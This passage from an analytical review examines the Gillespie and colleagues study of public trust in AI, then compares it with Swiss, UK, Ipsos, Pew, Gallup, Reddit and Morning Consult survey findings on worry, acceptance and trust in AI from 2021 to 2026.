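Gillespie and colleagues state in their notes that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred" from their data. They are less careful in the main text, where they describe drivers that influence trust. Their recommendations depend on that causal reading, because improving laws will raise trust only if people's opinions of the law affect trust.

The authors recommend enforceable national and international regulation, better governance inside organisations, and education in responsible AI use. When the radio programme The Wire featured Lockey in April 2025, Jessica O'Bryan's *Australian AI literacy and trust levels among the lowest worldwide* (2025) summarised the study as a call for more regulation, governance and education.

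In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, and regulation will not reassure people who don't know it exists. People covered by the European Union's AI Act rated their safeguards no higher than people in other advanced economies did. The authors point out that the first obligations under the Act applied only from February 2025, just after the survey ended. A later wave could therefore test whether regulation raises trust.

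Employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53%, compared with 40% of those without training), but they were also more likely to use it in careless or inappropriate ways (63% compared with 46%). This second difference remained after the team allowed for how often employees used AI. Training may make people both more careful and bolder, or bolder people may be more likely to seek training.

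The advice has also become more cautious. An earlier guide featuring Lockey and Gillespie, UQ Business School's *Trust in the machine*, was about how organisations could build trust in AI and encourage employees to accept it. The 2025 report says that high trust and use are not ends in themselves, and that employees should learn how far to trust a given system for a given task. The newer goal is better because the employees who trusted AI most were the least likely to check its work.

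For organisations, the main remedy is assurance. In the 2024 wave, 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place. But it is easy to agree that a safer system would be more trustworthy, and the question does not measure how much trust would rise or whether people would notice the safeguards.

KPMG has a direct interest in this remedy. In the University of Melbourne announcement, David Rowlands, KPMG's global head of AI, linked the public's wish for assurance to the firm's "Trusted AI" work for clients. The university team says it worked independently, and independent third-party assurance had the least support of the eight mechanisms in its survey, at 74%, which is inconvenient for a firm that sells assurance. The right to opt out of having one's data used had the most support, at 86%. The list still favours adoption, because all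 eight mechanisms are ways of making people comfortable with an AI system, and none is a decision not to use one.

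## What other surveys found, up to late 2026

Other teams surveyed the public before and after ChatGPT appeared, but they mostly asked about worry or acceptance rather than trust. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) point out that researchers often use such words interchangeably. The average paper in their review used the word "trust" more than 100 times, but only about one in ten focused on it. Worry can rise without trust falling, so a survey that finds more worry is only indirect evidence that trust fell.

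### Four before-and-after comparisons

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked Swiss adults how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) gives the results of a British survey on how concerning and how beneficial people found particular uses of AI. The results of the two institutes' second survey are in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 report of the same title. The polling company Ipsos asks people in many countries whether AI makes them nervous, and its *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) gives the changes since December 2021. Pew Research Center (2026), a US research organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

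| Survey | People surveyed | Dates compared | What the question measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Switzerland: 1,514, then 1,488 | Jan–Feb 2022, Jul–Aug 2023 | Acceptance: an AI decision is "not acceptable at all" | 24% → 30% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Britain: over 4,000, then UK: 3,513 | Nov 2022, Oct–Nov 2024 | Worry: concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims | 44% → 59% |
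| Ipsos | 22,816 in 31 countries in 2023 | Dec 2021, May–Jun 2023 | Worry: AI products and services "make me nervous" | +12 points |
| Ipsos | As above | As above | Trust: trusts companies that use AI as much as other companies | +3 points |
| Pew Research Center | US adults (3,488 in 2026) | Dec 2022, Jul–Aug 2023 | Worry: more concerned than excited | 38% → 52% |

Baumann and colleagues ran the same questionnaire twice, so the Swiss shift can't be explained by a changed definition of AI, which complicates the 17-country comparison. The questionnaire defined AI with examples such as voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and left out chatbots that write text. Two of the seven decisions, diagnosing a patient and choosing whom to interview for a job, are close to the healthcare and human resources use cases. The other five were detecting fake news, setting an insurance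 premium, granting a loan, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

When milder answers are included, the share of Swiss answers that called an AI decision unacceptable rose from 47% to 52%, and the share that called it acceptable fell from 36% to 32%. Support for leaving such decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Average acceptance fell significantly in four or five of the seven scenarios (the paper reports both numbers). The shift was moderate, and most people still favoured some mix of human and AI.

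In the UK, concern rose for all six uses of AI that appeared in both surveys: facial recognition in policing, driverless cars, robotic care assistants, and systems that assess cancer risk, loan applicants or welfare claims. Opinions of the benefits barely changed, apart from a slight improvement for facial recognition. The benefits outweighed the concerns for five of the six uses in the first survey, but for only three in the second, two years later. Over almost the same period, Gillespie and colleagues also found that expected benefits stayed flat while concern about risks rose.

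The second UK survey used a randomly selected panel, and 222 people answered by telephone, so it reached some people whom ordinary online panels miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute still calls the trend indicative rather than conclusive. The first survey left out Northern Ireland, and the second deliberately included more people on low incomes, with few digital skills or from ethnic minorities. The researchers weighted the results to correct for this.

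The Ipsos figures match the decline less closely. The rise in nervousness is a fair comparison because it covers the 24 countries that took part both times, according to Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI*. But the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, by three points, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found a nine-point fall in the share who thought benefits outweighed risks. Thirteen of their 17 countries were also in the 2023 Ipsos survey. Ipsos took its second reading in mid-2023, about a year and a half before their 2024 wave, so opinion of the benefits may have worsened later.

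The only change in trust in the table is a small rise. This is a weak test, because Ipsos asked people to compare companies that use AI with other companies, and someone who lost trust in both would give the same answer as before. Still, the other surveys confirm the growth in worry much better than they confirm the fall in trust.

### Worry jumped in the first half of 2023

Gillespie and colleagues have no readings between late 2022 and late 2024, so they can't tell whether trust dropped suddenly or gradually. Pew's yearly figures do show how quickly worry rose. In November 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, though the question was worded slightly differently. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

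The second rounds of the Swiss and Ipsos surveys were also finished by the summer of 2023, and both already showed a shift. If trust fell as worry rose, much of the fall in the 17-country comparison may have happened within nine months of ChatGPT's release. That leaves little time for experience with AI tools to have caused it, which is the explanation the authors suggest.

Other Ipsos results suggest that people were reacting more to what they thought AI would do than to what it had done to them. Between December 2021 and mid-2023, the share of people who said AI had profoundly changed their daily life rose one point, to 49%, while the share who expected it to do so in the next three to five years rose seven points, to 66%.

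In the UK, the increase in concern was especially large for AI that assesses welfare claims. Only 18% of people had heard of this use in 2024, so very few can have had a bad experience with it. The same respondents were fairly positive about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Some 63% thought them beneficial, 47% were concerned about them, and 40% had used one. If disappointing chatbots were the problem, it would be odd for people to think better of chatbots than of welfare software most had never heard of.

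News coverage is a plausible alternative explanation. Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of Swiss news had tripled, and they think stories about hallucinations and bias probably made people more sceptical, though they can't show this from their data. They also found that acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees and fell among people with less education. Graduates probably used chatbots more, and if so, using chatbots did not cause the decline. But 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT by August 2023, so experience could have played some part even that early.

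### Trust and distrust on Reddit

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), the one study that looked at what users write, draws on about 230,000 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample of 2,690 posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and the researchers used language models to label the rest. Trust was slightly more common than distrust, and the balance shifted around the release of major models. The most common reason for either was the writer's own experience.

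The posts start on the day ChatGPT came out, so they have no earlier baseline and don't contradict a fall in trust after 2022. Some of the forums are devoted to ChatGPT and its maker, OpenAI, and their members are hardly typical of the public.

The researchers also use "trust" loosely. One of their examples is a post by a student who was pleased that ChatGPT made physics easier to revise, which is closer to satisfaction than to a willingness to be vulnerable. The annotators often disagreed, too, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the study suggests that enthusiasts did not steadily turn against generative AI once they had used it for a while.

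### The United States since 2023

Pew's national figure stayed flat because concern rose sharply in some age groups and fell sharply in others. The table shows the percentage of Americans in each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
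| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

In 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, slightly more among the over-50s than among the young. Since then it has risen to a majority among the under-30s and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. If about a quarter of the 2026 sample was in the 50-to-64 group, the group's margin of error would be roughly four points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

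Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Concern rose by one point over the same period. If using chatbots generally made people worried, the 16-point rise in use should have raised national concern by more than that. Experience may reassure some people and alarm others. Most of the remaining non-users are 50 or older. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, and concern is now growing fastest among the young.

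Worry about jobs may explain young people's falling trust in AI better than chatbot errors do. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%. People starting their careers have the most to lose if AI does reduce jobs, but falling trust and growing pessimism about jobs could also have a common cause, such as more negative news.

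A second American series does measure trust, but it began only in 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, this trust fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

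Gillespie and colleagues have not published how confidence in the organisations behind AI changed after 2022. The American figures show it recovering for two years and then slipping, but they start too late to show whether it fell when ChatGPT was released.

Gallup also asks whether AI does more harm than good. The share of Americans who thought so was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's measure of concern barely changed in the first part of that period, so the improvement up to 2025 may depend on how the question was worded. The two pollsters' results are much more consistent for young adults. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

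This renewed pessimism does not seem to come from a lower opinion of what AI can do. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans became less likely to think that AI performs worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). Most of those who changed their view now rate AI as about equal to people. If people were discovering AI's limits, as the authors suggested, these ratings should have moved the other way, although the authors were explaining the years up to 2024.

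Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In the February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. These figures don't show a trend, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the worry came from outside people's own experience.

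### Other countries since 2023

Internationally, worry has levelled off as well. In 2023, 52% of people across 31 countries told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, and 54% said it made them excited. Two years later, the figures across 30 countries were 53% and 52%, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) concludes that attitudes have changed little since the sudden shift when ChatGPT appeared. The numbers of nervous and excited people are still almost equal, and many people are both.

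International averages can hide opposite trends in different countries, just as the American average hides opposite trends in different age groups. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, a share similar to that in the US, Italy, Australia and Greece. In South Korea the share was 16%. Each figure is a single reading and can't show a trend by itself, but the figures for Brazil and South Korea fit the opposite trends in those countries in the 17-country comparison.

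The results that fit worst with a general loss of trust come from the commercial pollster Morning Consult. Its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rose over the previous year in nearly every country tracked. Distrust was almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. In the US, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it). Across Africa, South America and Asia, net trust averaged about +50 points.

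Trust in a brand differs from trust in AI. A person can be happy with Gemini and still object to an algorithm that screens job applications, and Brazilians can be worried about AI while South Americans in general trust the best-known chatbots. The Morning Consult figures also cover the year up to 2026, so trust could have fallen by late 2024 and recovered since. Japan would be the clearest case, because willingness to rely on AI had fallen most there and Morning Consult now singles it out for how quickly trust in AI is rising.

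If this is right, differences between countries have also grown since the 2024 wave, with trust in AI brands falling in the US and rising in most others.

Only a new survey with the original questions could settle whether willingness to rely on AI has recovered, and the team does not appear to have published one since its 2025 report. Its trend for 12 of the 17 countries is based on data from only two points in time. It has no data for any of the 17 from 2023, when Americans' worry about AI jumped, or from after January 2025.
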